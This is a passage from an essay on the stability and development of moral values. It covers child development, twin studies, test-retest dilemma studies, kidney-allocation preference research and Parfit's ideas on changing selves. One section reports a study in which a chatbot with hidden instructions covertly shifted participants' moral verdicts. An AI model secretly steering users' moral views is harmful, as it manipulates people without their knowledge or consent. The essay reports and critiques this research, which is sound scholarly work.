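In the study, children's values already had a fairly coherent structure at the first questionnaire in the great majority of samples, which gives little support to the idea that they start out disorganized. Across all 13 maps based on the children's own answers, only one value, self-direction among the youngest Swiss children, appeared in the region opposite to where the theory puts it. Misfit was lower in the older samples, but the link between misfit and change was about equally strong at all ages.

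Careless answering could explain some of that link. A child who picks answers at random will fit the map badly and will probably give different answers next time, even if the child's values have not changed. The misfit score and the apparent change are also both calculated from the first questionnaire, so a single mistake in it can raise both. Consistent with this, the pooled correlations were 0.20 to 0.40 for change between the first two questionnaires and 0.15 to 0.29 for the trend over three or more, which depends less on any one set of answers. The comparison is rough because only nine samples had enough questionnaires to calculate a trend.

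The data are also incomplete, as only 4,519 participants, or 63 per cent, had all the information needed to compare the first two questionnaires. And the main analysis measures how much children changed but doesn't show whether their values became more coherent, so some may have exchanged one unusual combination of values for another.

### Parents, peers and genes

Children learn values from people who do not agree with one another. Makarova and colleagues describe families as the primary influence and schools as a secondary one. They point out that teachers bring two sets of values to the classroom, the ones they hold and the ones they want to pass on. These may differ from each other and from what pupils learn at home. A school may also find it difficult to encourage children both to outdo their classmates and to be kind to them. Friends become more influential during primary school, and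 especially in adolescence, when young people distance themselves from their parents' norms.

Parents can affect children's reasons as well as their priorities. Sengsavang and colleagues found that children with better relationships with their parents more often gave other people's needs as a reason to behave well. This is only a correlation, and it may arise partly because considerate children are easier to get on with. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* describes an experiment that gives better evidence that adults can influence children. Children who spent time with a mentor became more helpful and generous than a comparison group, and the difference was still visible two years later.

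Children also learn what they value from what they do. *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom* (Scholz-Kuhn, Makarova and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that values and behaviour influence each other. In Israel, for example, adolescents whose aggression declined went on to put more importance on caring for others. One theory is that people infer what matters to them by observing their own behaviour. If so, someone who takes up a new role may acquire some of the values that go with it, as Karin may have done in her first years of selling.

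Parents pass on genes as well as lessons, so if Karin's values resemble her mother's, that does not prove her mother taught them to her. Twin studies help separate the two influences. Identical twins share virtually all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins have more similar values than fraternal twins do, genes are a likely reason.

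Suppose identical twins' ratings of achievement correlate at 0.45 and fraternal twins' ratings at 0.25. In the simplest calculation, the genetic share of the variation is twice the difference, or 0.40. Subtracting this from the identical twins' correlation leaves 0.05 for the ways a shared home makes twins alike. The remaining 0.55 comes from experiences the twins do not share and from measurement error.

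These figures are invented, but the genetic share is realistic. In *Work Values* (1992), Keller, Bouchard and colleagues studied a few dozen pairs of twins raised apart and attributed about 40 per cent of the variation in what the twins valued in a job to genes. The other 60 per cent combined environment and error. Studies of twins raised together usually find that their shared home explains little of the variation in their values.

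Parents may still matter a good deal. They may treat their children differently, and the same lesson may affect two children differently. A lesson that every family in a country teaches will not produce differences between families. The calculation also assumes that people do not treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their values.

Genetic influence counts against the idea that children assemble their values entirely from what they hear, but it doesn't show that they inherit a consistent set. Karin's genes may have inclined her both to compete and to avoid conflict, and these inclinations could oppose each other all her life. A heritability of 40 per cent describes differences between people in a particular population, so nobody can use it to work out how much of Karin's honesty she inherited. Even identical twins from the same home often have different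 priorities, so inborn leanings, like the latent values that Ammann rejected, do not determine what an adult will care about.

### One system or several concerns?

Several findings suggest that children's values become more systematic as they grow up. Scholz-Kuhn and colleagues report that children's choices between values become more consistent from about five to nine, and that the importance they give each value is already quite stable at ten. Older children describe their values in more general terms and refer less to particular acts. Over time, compatible values tend to change together and conflicting ones in opposite directions. In Western countries, primary-school children come to value caring for others more, and power and achievement less. Later, they typically come to value openness to change more than conservation.

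The structure of children's values can become less coherent again as they approach adolescence. Even a twelve-year-old whose values fit the circle perfectly may be as torn between winning and helping a friend as a six-year-old whose values do not.

Children get better at dealing with such conflicts as they grow older. Gasser and colleagues describe research in which older children were more willing than younger ones to accept a child's lie about having disobeyed a teacher who had told the child to hit somebody or end a friendship. The older children still thought that people should generally be honest, but they had learned that other concerns sometimes matter more. When a child leaves someone out of a group, older children are also more likely to consider the harm to that person, the needs of the group and the individual friendships together, and to judge according to the circumstances.

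Some younger children can also combine a moral conviction with respect for other people's choices. McGuire and colleagues cite a study of American children aged six to ten who had become vegetarians out of concern for animals, although their families ate meat. The children thought eating meat was acceptable for people who had not committed to avoiding it.

As children develop, their priorities seem to become more orderly, and they seem to get better at managing a range of different values. The evidence fits social domain theory best and gives little support to Kohlberg's hope that one kind of reasoning will eventually replace the others. The sceptic is right that children often learn a norm before they give it weight, and that they learn from people who disagree with one another, but "always contradictory" is too strong. Most children have a recognisable structure of values by the time they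 start school, and much of what looks like contradiction is a conflict between things they have good reason to care about.

This conclusion may not apply everywhere. Daniel and colleagues point out that their samples were mostly Western, and that people in some cultures tend to accept contradictions and look for a compromise between them. Children in those cultures may feel less pressure to make their values consistent, and may be no less mature for it.

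## Whether changing answers show changing values or noise

Adults can be inconsistent too, even when they are asked the same question a week apart. Suppose a researcher asks Karin at 60 whether it is wrong to tell a woman with dementia that her dead husband will be home later. On Monday she says it is wrong, and the following Monday she says it is not, though nobody has given her a new argument.

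One explanation is measurement error. Karin has a settled view, but the survey didn't record it, perhaps because she misread the question or ticked the wrong box. Another is that her values are fixed but she applies them inconsistently. She cares about honesty and kindness equally on both Mondays, but the second comes after a painful evening with her mother, so kindness is more on her mind. Or she may have no settled value that bears on the question and make up an answer whenever somebody asks.

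Karin's daughter would need to know which explanation is true. If Karin's answers changed because of measurement error, her daughter should ask more carefully. If Karin applies fixed values unsteadily, the values can still be preserved, although they won't predict every verdict. If Karin has no settled value here, there is nothing on this question to preserve. The long-running surveys of adults' priorities can't show which explanation is right, because they didn't include questions about particular cases.

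### The same dilemma a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people, nearly all British, six dilemmas in which causing one person's death would save five others. In the best-known dilemma of this kind, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Participants rated each act from 1 (the person should definitely do it) to 7 (definitely should not), then rated it again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names for the second round so that people would be less likely to remember the dilemmas.

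The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66 on average. About half of the ratings shifted, by nearly two points on average. Many of these shifts were only changes of degree, but 14 per cent of ratings crossed the midpoint, meaning that the person switched from favouring the act to opposing it, or the reverse. These ratings moved by 3.6 points on average, so most of them were not small shifts around the middle of the scale.

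Forty-six per cent of people never crossed the midpoint, a third crossed it on one dilemma, and very few crossed it on more than two, so a few careless participants could not have produced this pattern.

People's answers to general moral statements have been about as stable as their answers to dilemmas like these, even though dilemmas set moral concerns against each other. When other researchers asked people twice about general statements, the correlations were similar to those for dilemmas, ranging from 0.68 to 0.82 in one study and from 0.46 to 0.75 in another. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) compared dilemmas with two questionnaires of general moral statements and found them about equally stable. This is some evidence against the idea that people have fixed values but apply them inconsistently, because in that case their support for general principles should be steadier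 than their verdicts on hard cases.

### Did people change their minds for reasons?

Karin might have spent the week thinking about what she says to her mother and come to a better view. To find out how often this happens, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited the same people back after another week and analysed the answers of 241 of them.

If people had changed their minds for reasons, the changes should have lasted. But ratings that crossed the midpoint between the first two rounds had almost five times the usual odds of crossing back in the third. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that the changes did not generally persist.

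That conclusion seems too strong. About 12 per cent of all ratings crossed the midpoint between the second and third rounds. Together with the odds, this implies that very roughly a third of the reversed ratings went back to their original side. About half should have gone back if people had picked a side at random each time while their own leanings stayed the same, and none should have if every reversal had been a lasting change of mind. The result lies between the two, so some of the changes may well have been real.

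They have better evidence that reasons don't explain most of the instability. Sixteen per cent of participants said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it with someone. If reasons explained most of the instability, these people should have made most of the changes. They made only 17 per cent of the shifts and 19 per cent of the reversals between the first two rounds, barely more than their share. Tests of open-mindedness and reflective thinking also barely predicted whose answers would change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that people often misjudge why they changed their minds, so this evidence doesn't rule out reasons that participants had forgotten or never noticed.

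### Choosing who gets a kidney

Two or three answers are too few to show how steady one person's choices are. Developers who train AI systems on people's moral choices usually ask each person only once, so Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) collected more answers from each person in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions within two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients and chose who in each pair should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including the years of life they would gain, how many children depended on them, how much they used to drink, and whether they had committed violent crimes. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with their layouts shuffled to make them harder to recognise.

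Keswani and colleagues calculate a person's response stability for each repeated pair.

response stability = (times the person chose their more frequent answer) ÷ (times they saw the pair)

If Karin sees a pair ten times and chooses patient A eight times, her response stability is 0.8. The lowest possible score is 0.5, but somebody who tossed a coin each time would score about 0.62 on average, because ten tosses usually don't split five to five. A score of 0.8 is therefore closer to chance than it seems. If we picked two of Karin's ten answers at random, they would differ about 36 per cent of the time.

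On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They did so least when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and more often when the features were evenly divided.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues had found the same pattern in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), a smaller study that analysed 52 people over as many as ten sessions. Response stability was about 99 per cent when nearly everyone agreed about which patient should get the kidney, and 86 to 88 per cent for controversial pairs. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six repeated pairs.

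Boerstler and colleagues also have good evidence that carelessness was not the main cause of the changed answers. After each choice, a window asked participants to confirm it or go back, and they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. People also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, whereas someone clicking without reading would be faster. For one controversial pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual ones. Simple measurement error is therefore unlikely, though people may still take an imaginary patient less seriously than a real one.

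### How fixed values can produce changing answers

Both teams analyse the choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model in which a person scores each patient by weighting the patient's features and adding them up. The difference between the two scores determines how likely the person is to choose each patient.

ln(chance of choosing A ÷ chance of choosing B) = A's total − B's total

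Suppose Karin gives a weight of 0.2 to each year of life gained and 0.6 to each dependent child. The table shows what she would do in three cases.

| Extra years A would gain | Extra children B has | A's total minus B's | Chance that Karin chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 4.0 | 98% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.4 | 80% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.2 | 55% |

Karin's weights are the same throughout, but her answers are almost perfectly steady in the first case and close to random in the last. So we should expect someone with fixed values to give unstable answers in hard cases. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by estimating each person's weights. In the controversial pairs, people's answers were less steady when their own weights made the two patients nearly equal.

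The model does not include a cause for the randomness. Karin may be tired one day, or may happen to think of her daughter. She may also think two patients have equally good claims, in which case she can pick one on Tuesday and the other on Friday without having changed her mind.

### Does the rule change as well as the answer?

If people's weights change from one session to the next, fixed values can't be the whole explanation. Keswani and colleagues therefore measured what they call model stability. They fitted a simple statistical rule to predict a person's 60 choices in one session, and a second rule to predict the same person's choices in another session. They then applied both rules to 10,000 random pairs of patients and counted how often the rules picked the same patient, correcting for chance agreement. A score of 1 means the rules always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often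 than expected by chance.

Agreement between the rules fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Keswani and colleagues divided participants into four groups by splitting them at the median on both kinds of stability.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted rule | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Began with a fairly simple rule and simplified it further |
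| Steady | Changing | 49 | Began with a more complex rule and simplified it |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | Went on using many features in much the same way |
| Unsteady | Changing | 153 | Used many features and kept changing their importance |

People in the first two groups relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired and looking for a shortcut, or they may have been working out what they thought, as people often do when they face an unfamiliar choice many times. Keswani and colleagues leave both possibilities open. The later answers express a person's values better than the earlier ones if the person was working out what they thought, but worse if they were getting tired.

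People in the last group may have varied more or less at random. They decided faster than the 55 whose rule stayed steady, which suggests that they thought less about each pair. The size of this group doesn't indicate how common such people are, because splitting participants at the median always puts about half of them on the unsteady side. If somebody answers partly at random, the rules fitted to their answers will differ between sessions even if their values never change.

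Boerstler and colleagues tried to measure how much of the disagreement between fitted models comes from the fitting. They invented a participant who always followed one strict rule, and fitted a separate model to this participant's answers in each session. These models agreed on about 88 per cent of all possible pairs. Models of the same real person in different sessions agreed on about 80 per cent, so fitting alone does not account for all of the disagreement. Models of two different people agreed on about 74 per cent, so people resembled themselves only slightly more than they resembled strangers. This comparison understates people's consistency, because the models of different people were fitted to answers from all their sessions and so contained less fitting error.

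Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 88 and 80 per cent as evidence that people change how they decide. This evidence is weaker than it appears because their invented participant never wavered. A fairer comparison would use one with fixed weights who wavers in close cases as often as real people do. If real people's models still agreed less than this participant's, the real people's weights would probably be changing.

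### Five minutes with a chatbot

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to change people's moral verdicts. In Hong Kong, 53 participants rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who does poor work, and in another, a teacher hits a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four acts, the chatbot discussed the act and had hidden instructions to shift the rating. For the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

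The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random.

| | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chat about something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

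So the chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose Karin usually gives the manager a 6 but varies by about a point from day to day. If she says 7 today, her next rating will probably be lower, whatever anyone says to her in between. The average for the other four acts can't reveal this effect, because it combines high ratings that would drift down with low ones that would drift up.

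To account for this problem, Teng and colleagues divided the comparison acts into those people had first rated above 5 and those they had first rated below 5. Immediately after the chats about other topics, the ratings of neither group had changed significantly, while ratings of the acts the chatbot had argued about had moved in the intended direction. Two weeks later, the high comparison ratings had fallen significantly and the low ones had risen slightly. The ratings that the chatbot had lowered did not change significantly over those two weeks. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted and was independent of regression to the mean.

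The check is stronger evidence for an immediate effect than for a lasting one. By the follow-up, the comparison ratings had started to catch up, so part of the apparent two-week effect would probably have occurred without any persuasion. A better test would take ratings that started at the same level and compare their total change, from first rating to last, with and without persuasion.

Even the immediate result has another possible explanation. After five minutes discussing cats and dogs, people can easily remember the number they gave and repeat it, whereas people who have discussed the act itself for five minutes are more likely to think again, and their new rating may move towards the middle. A third chatbot that discussed the act without taking a side would help to separate persuasion from reconsideration.

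The paper's title refers to moral values, but Teng and colleagues measured verdicts on eight acts and did not ask participants how important fairness or kindness was to them. They also chose acts that people in a pilot study rated near the middle of the scale, where ratings had the most room to move. The chatbot argued for leniency by pointing to things like the wrongdoer's motives and the pressure they were under. Somebody who hears that the manager was afraid of his family may judge him less harshly while valuing fairness as much as before. Whether a secretly induced change deserves any respect is a separate question.

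### Defending the opposite answer

The best evidence that people lack settled moral views comes from an experiment that used a magic trick. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate how far they agreed with 12 moral statements. Some people rated general principles, and others rated topical issues, such as whether the state should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a slip of paper had stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed different wording underneath. Two of the statements were now reversed, so somebody who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail appeared to think it should be allowed.

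Participants noticed fewer than half of the reversals of their answers, even counting suspicions they mentioned only afterwards. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one reversal, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Psychologists call this choice blindness. Participants were more likely to notice the reversal of a strong rating, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale.

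Hall and colleagues consider two explanations for why people reverse their attitudes within minutes, and dislike both. If such attitudes are not real, about half of the Swedish population has no real attitude to the most prominent moral issues. If the rating scale is to blame, a great many other surveys are meaningless too. They also suggest, more charitably, that people who don't hold rigidly to their first answer may be open-minded about difficult questions.

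People's political attitudes can also change durably after they accept and explain answers they never gave, as Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) found in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. *Depolarizing American voters* proposes that people treat their survey responses as their own behaviour and infer the reasons behind them. If so, Karin might read that she had called the evening lie acceptable, think of good reasons for it, and come to believe them.

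Other results suggest that people retain something of their original answer. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found that people in Argentina were less confident about the swapped answers than about their real ones, even when they had not noticed the swap. Their voting intentions did not change, unlike those of Swedes in earlier work. If people's answers did not reflect any underlying view, it is hard to see why a false one should make them less sure.

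Choice blindness also seems to be more common when people care less. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI-written replies, then showed them the one they had rejected as if they had picked it. They failed to notice 91 per cent of the swaps, compared with rather more than half in the Swedish study. The experiments differ in many ways, but the gap is what we would expect if moral opinions are more settled than passing impressions of a text. Luttrell and Togans (2021) provide more direct evidence. They followed people's attitudes to 19 topics over time in five studies and found that the more people saw an attitude as moral, the more stable it was, even after allowing for how certain they were and how important they thought the topic. The size of the effect varied between topics.

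### What would tell the explanations apart

The three explanations make different predictions, although one person's answers could easily be unstable for more than one reason.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Measurement error | Clearer questions and real consequences remove most of the changes |
| Fixed values, unsteadily applied | Changes occur mostly in close cases and follow mood or wording, while the weights behind the answers stay the same |
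| No settled value | The weights themselves change, and people readily adopt an answer that someone else supplies |

To test for measurement error, researchers could compare survey answers with decisions that matter to the people who make them, such as doctors' actual organ allocations. They could also ask participants how tired or upset they were each time they answered. If answers changed with mood, the variation would reflect something real about the participants, and "measurement error" would describe it poorly.

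Comparing answers over short and long intervals, as with the Dutch panel, would show whether people are drifting or varying around a settled position. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, the first and second answers correlated at 0.66, and the second and third at 0.74. The first and third would correlate at about 0.49 if people were drifting, but about as strongly as the other two pairs if they were varying around a settled position.

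Researchers could also check whether the concerns behind the verdicts stay steady. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a method that uses a person's answers to several versions of a dilemma to estimate how sensitive they are to consequences and to moral norms, and how much they prefer doing nothing. If Karin's sensitivity to consequences and norms stayed the same for months while her individual verdicts went back and forth, that would be strong evidence that she was applying fixed values inconsistently. *To kill or not to kill*, a review of such measures, reports that the stability of an earlier version of this method is unknown because longitudinal studies are lacking.

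For now, fixed values applied unsteadily best explain the kidney studies. People with no relevant values would not give the same answer 99 per cent of the time in easy cases, and answers change mostly when a person with fixed weights would waver. The choice-blindness results are harder to explain this way, because many of the reversed answers were strong. On issues people have opinions about but rarely have to act on, some probably work out their view while explaining it.

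Every evening Karin has to decide what to tell her mother, so she has had more practice with this question than the people in the park had with theirs. Her daughter could find out what Karin thinks by asking her on ten different days. If Karin called the lie acceptable eight times and wrong twice, her daughter would know which way Karin leans and also that she finds it a close call, which a single answer could not have shown.

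## When a changed value is still the same value

Ten answers from Karin at 60 would show what she thinks now, but not whether she still has the value she called honesty at 25 or a different one with the same name. Anyone who wants to preserve values but let them change has to distinguish these cases, because otherwise any value could pass as a later form of the original.

### Two people who start with the same rule

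At 25, Karin and her former classmate Paul both believe that honesty means saying nothing false. By 60, Karin believes it means not misleading anyone. Paul, who also sells property, comes to a very different view.

| Paul's age | What he thinks honesty requires |
|---|---|
| 25 | Say nothing false |
| 32 | Say nothing false, apart from polite phrases that nobody believes |
| 40 | Say nothing false, apart from those phrases and small untruths that spare people pain |
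| 48 | Treat people well, which is the point of honesty, and say what will do them good |
| 60 | Tell buyers whatever will make them happy with the house, because blunt facts are unkind |

Paul has a reason for every step, yet he ends up thinking he ought to say things he once thought he must never say. There are at least five ways to try to distinguish his change from Karin's.

One test is whether the new value has the same content in more detail. If so, it permits and forbids everything the old value did, and also settles cases that the old one left open. At seven, Karin had never considered whether silence can deceive, so a rule against misleading silence would only have filled a gap. But at 40, her new rule forbids the silence about the buyer's roof that her old rule permitted. "Do not mislead" also allows some things that "say nothing false" forbids, such as a tall story that everyone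 recognises as a joke. Strictly speaking, Karin fails this test. She would even agree with the first change Paul made.

We could relax the test and require only that the new rule serve the same purpose as the old one. Karin would say the purpose was always to keep people from believing false things, and Paul would say it was always to treat them well. The words "say nothing false" fit both accounts equally well. Like Ammann's Clara, Karin could also have refined her honesty in another direction, such as by deciding how much effort people must make to avoid misleading others.

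Another test is whether an unbroken chain of small steps links the old value to the new one. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) distinguishes two ways a person's past and present can be linked. Connectedness means direct links, such as remembering an experience or keeping a character trait. Continuity means a chain of such links. Someone who has forgotten a day long ago is still continuous with it in memory if, on every day since, they remembered the day before.

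A test of continuity is too weak because both Karin and Paul pass it. Suppose Paul gives verdicts on 100 cases and then changes in ten steps, each time reversing his verdict on ten that he has not reversed before. Each step changes only ten verdicts, but by the end he has reversed all 100.

Connectedness works better, because Karin at 60 still agrees with most of her verdicts from 25, while Paul agrees with few of his. But connectedness comes in degrees, so there is no exact point at which Paul's honesty stops being honesty. Parfit compares the survival of a person to that of a nation. He argues that once we know how far the English people and their political system continued after the Norman Conquest, there is no further fact about whether the nation survived. The same seems true of values. If Karin's daughter knows which of her mother's verdicts changed and why, she learns nothing more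 by deciding whether to call the value the same.

She could instead ask whether the earlier self would have endorsed the change. Paul at 25 would be appalled by Paul at 60, so Paul's change fails this test. The test has to use the original Paul's judgment, because each later Paul would approve of the next. Karin at 25 might have welcomed a stricter rule, since she was already a little ashamed of her silences, or she might have called it ruinous for business.

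Some changes pass this test easily. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued frivolity slightly more. But the test lets the least experienced self veto a change. For example, a young man who despises foreigners would also be appalled to hear that he will one day marry one.

Endorsement by the later self is much easier to get, and both Karin and Paul have it. Another of Pettigrew's examples shows how little such endorsement can prove. Deborah has a virus, and a child she conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about 40. If she waits three months, there is no risk. If she conceives now, she will probably love that particular child so much that she will be glad she did not wait. Her gladness would be sincere, but it gives her no good reason to conceive now. Later selves can also regret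 a change that seems worthwhile. Cheragh knows that writing her novel would raise her literary standards so far that she would wish she had never written it.

The last test is whether the change had a legitimate cause. Karin's did, because she thought about the sales that shamed her and argued about them with her brother. Paul's case is harder. Nobody tricked him, but he earned more commission after every step, so he had a motive to find his own reasons convincing. Even if his reasons had been excellent, the value he holds at 60 would still conflict with the one he began with. A legitimate cause can be a reason to respect a new value, but it doesn't make it the same as the old one. Conversely, if a chatbot with hidden instructions, like the one in the Hong Kong experiment, had talked Karin into "do not mislead", the cause would have been suspect but the content would have been the same.

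### The nobleman and his wife

Sometimes a person has plainly lost an old value, and the people around them have to decide whether it still has any authority. In Parfit's example, a young Russian nobleman means to give the land he will inherit to the peasants. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind and asks for it. He also asks her to think of him as gone if he loses his socialist ideals.

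In middle age, the nobleman asks his wife to break her promise. Normally, the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. But she made hers to the young socialist, and if he has in effect ceased to exist, nobody can release her. Parfit contrasts this with a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. The friend can ignore the begging because craving clouds the smoker's judgment. The nobleman's judgment is clear, so his wife needs a different reason to refuse, which is that she made her promise to an earlier self.

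*Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) uses the same idea against Parfit. If the older man is a separate self, then the younger man had no right to give away his land, because nobody can bind someone else by a promise. The wife is also about twenty years older, so her promise may now bind her less. Her husband has lost his socialism but kept many of his memories, traits and projects, so he should keep some right to release her. Beck adds that if the young man counts as dead, she is his widow and no longer anyone's wife, so she could not consent to revoke the document even if she wanted to.

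These are strong objections to treating the older man as somebody else. The wife may still have an ordinary reason to refuse, since she gave her word and the peasants may be counting on the land. But suppose instead that a young miser makes his wife promise never to let him give the land away, and he becomes generous in middle age. The argument about earlier selves applies equally to him, yet few people would want his wife to keep that promise. Much of our sympathy for the young socialist therefore seems to come from approving of his ideals, rather than from a general belief that earlier values keep their authority.

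When no promise has been made, a person's earlier values often seem to give them little reason to act on those values now. In Pettigrew's example, Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, then lost all interest in music and decided to study particle physics. If friends invite her to join a band on the day a university offers her a place, it would be odd to tell her that she owes it to her younger self to join the band.

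### Does a changed friend seem like the same person?

Like the nobleman's wife, many people think that a man who loses his ideals becomes somebody else. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) found across five studies that people regard moral traits as the most important part of a person's identity.

In one study, 148 Americans read about Jim, who receives a partial brain transplant after a car accident. Each read one of five versions and then rated the statement that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when Jim's mind had not changed, 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or all his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his moral conscience. Since 4 was neutral, even the last group only leaned towards saying that the patient was no longer Jim.

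In another study, closer to Karin's situation, 79 Americans imagined meeting a friend they had known at 25 and had not seen for 40 years. They rated how much each of 56 possible changes would alter the friend's true self, from 0 per cent (no impact) to 100 per cent (completely alters it).

| Kind of change | Average rating (%) |
|---|---|
| Morality | 62 |
| Personality | 45 |
| Basic cognition, such as attention span | 38 |
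| Memory | 36 |
| Preferences | 31 |
| Perception | 30 |

The basic result seems reliable. *The essential moral self*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications, lists a successful 2025 replication by Feldman and Wong, which also compared morality with ideology and religion.

But these judgments do not help to tell growth from corruption. In the study of the old friend, becoming honest counted as about as large a change (61 per cent) as becoming more likely to steal (60). Becoming cruel scored somewhat higher, at 71, but becoming generous also scored 61. *Investigating the Moral Self* likewise reports that moral improvement and moral decline both disrupt perceived identity more than memory loss does.

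It is also unclear what people mean when they deny that someone is the same person. *Me, My (Moral) Self, and I*, a review of this research, notes concerns about asking whether a patient is "still Jim". Someone might say that an old friend is no longer the man they knew and still expect him to repay a loan, meaning that he has changed greatly rather than been replaced. People may also be thinking about their relationships. Heiphetz, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) found that adults see widely shared moral beliefs as especially central to identity, apparently because they expect a change in those beliefs to alter friendships. The effect on a friendship is a good reason to care whether a friend has become cruel, but it does not show which of his values should decide what happens to his land.

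Strohminger and Nichols say they aim to describe how ordinary people think about identity. They did not ask about anyone whose honesty became stricter or more precise, so we can't tell from their figures whether people would regard Karin's change as a change of self.

### Margo's antibiotics

Unlike the nobleman, who changed his mind, a person with dementia can lose their values without having any reason to change them. *Advance directives in dementia care* (Shelton and Geppert, 2024) discusses Margo, who plainly enjoyed her life with dementia. Years earlier, she had made clear that she did not want her life extended if she developed advanced dementia. If she caught a pneumonia that antibiotics would easily cure, her doctors would have to decide whether to withhold them.

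An advance directive has authority only if the later patient is the person who signed it. Some philosophers hold that a person survives only through psychological continuity, so someone who has lost all important connections to their earlier memories and personality has become a new person. Margo's directive would then be another person's instruction to let her die. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin takes this challenge seriously but replies that personal identity survives dementia, so he sees no obstacle to letting Margo's earlier judgment about her life as a whole prevail.

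*Dworkin on Dementia* (Dresser, 1995) argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death if patients can still enjoy their lives and take part in them. *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (Dresser, 2018) argues for limiting the power of directives because people are poor at deciding in advance and because society has moral and legal duties to people living with disabilities. Neither reason depends on Margo having become someone else, so people who agree that she is the same person throughout can still disagree about the antibiotics.

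They disagree about whether a value keeps its authority after a person loses it without replacing it. The nobleman compared his old ideals with his new ones and preferred the new ones, so his wife can weigh his considered judgment against the promise. Margo never reconsidered her wish, so no later judgment of hers conflicts with the directive, which favours Dworkin. But a person can have interests without having a view about her whole life, and Margo's enjoyment of lunch counts no less because a disease destroyed her earlier values.

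Dresser seems right about the antibiotics, since following the directive would take away everything Margo still has. The case for honoring earlier values is stronger when doing so takes little from the later person. If Margo had wanted a religious funeral, her family should arrange one even if she had long forgotten her faith.

### Letting every self count

Perhaps nobody has to choose between earlier and later values. Pettigrew proposes that a person should take account of the values of all their selves. In one of his examples, which resembles the nobleman's case, Fernando can make a binding decision to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but he expects that once he retires, he will prefer to leave the money to his children.

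In the proposal, each self gives every option a utility, a number for how good the option seems by that self's values. The person then takes a weighted average of the selves' utilities for each option.

overall utility = (past weight × past utility) + (present weight × present utility) + (future weight × future utility)

If the outcomes are uncertain, the person also considers how likely each one is. Suppose the nobleman has signed nothing, inherits at 35, and can give away all of his land, half of it or none. The utilities below are invented for this example.

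| | Give all | Give half | Keep all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past self, aged 20 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Present self, aged 35 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Future self, aged 60 | 0 | 5 | 9 |

The next table shows the averages for three sets of weights.

| Weights (past, present, future) | Give all | Give half | Keep all | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 5.0 | 5.3 | 4.3 | Give half |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 2.6 | Give all |
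| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | Keep all |

Any of the three options can win, depending on the weights, although the values themselves are the same in every row. The second half of Pettigrew's book is about how to set the weights. He considers a rule from Parfit that gives less weight to selves with weaker psychological connections to the present one. This is reasonable if people care about their own futures because of those connections. But shared values are part of connectedness, so the rule gives the least weight to the selves whose values differ most from present ones, and tends to favour whatever the person values now.

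Each self's utilities also have to be on the same scale. If the future self's utilities were all twice as large, equal weights would favour keeping the land, by 7.3 to 7.0. The nobleman would need to know whether he will care twice as much at 60 or will only use bigger numbers. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to how selves could share a scale.

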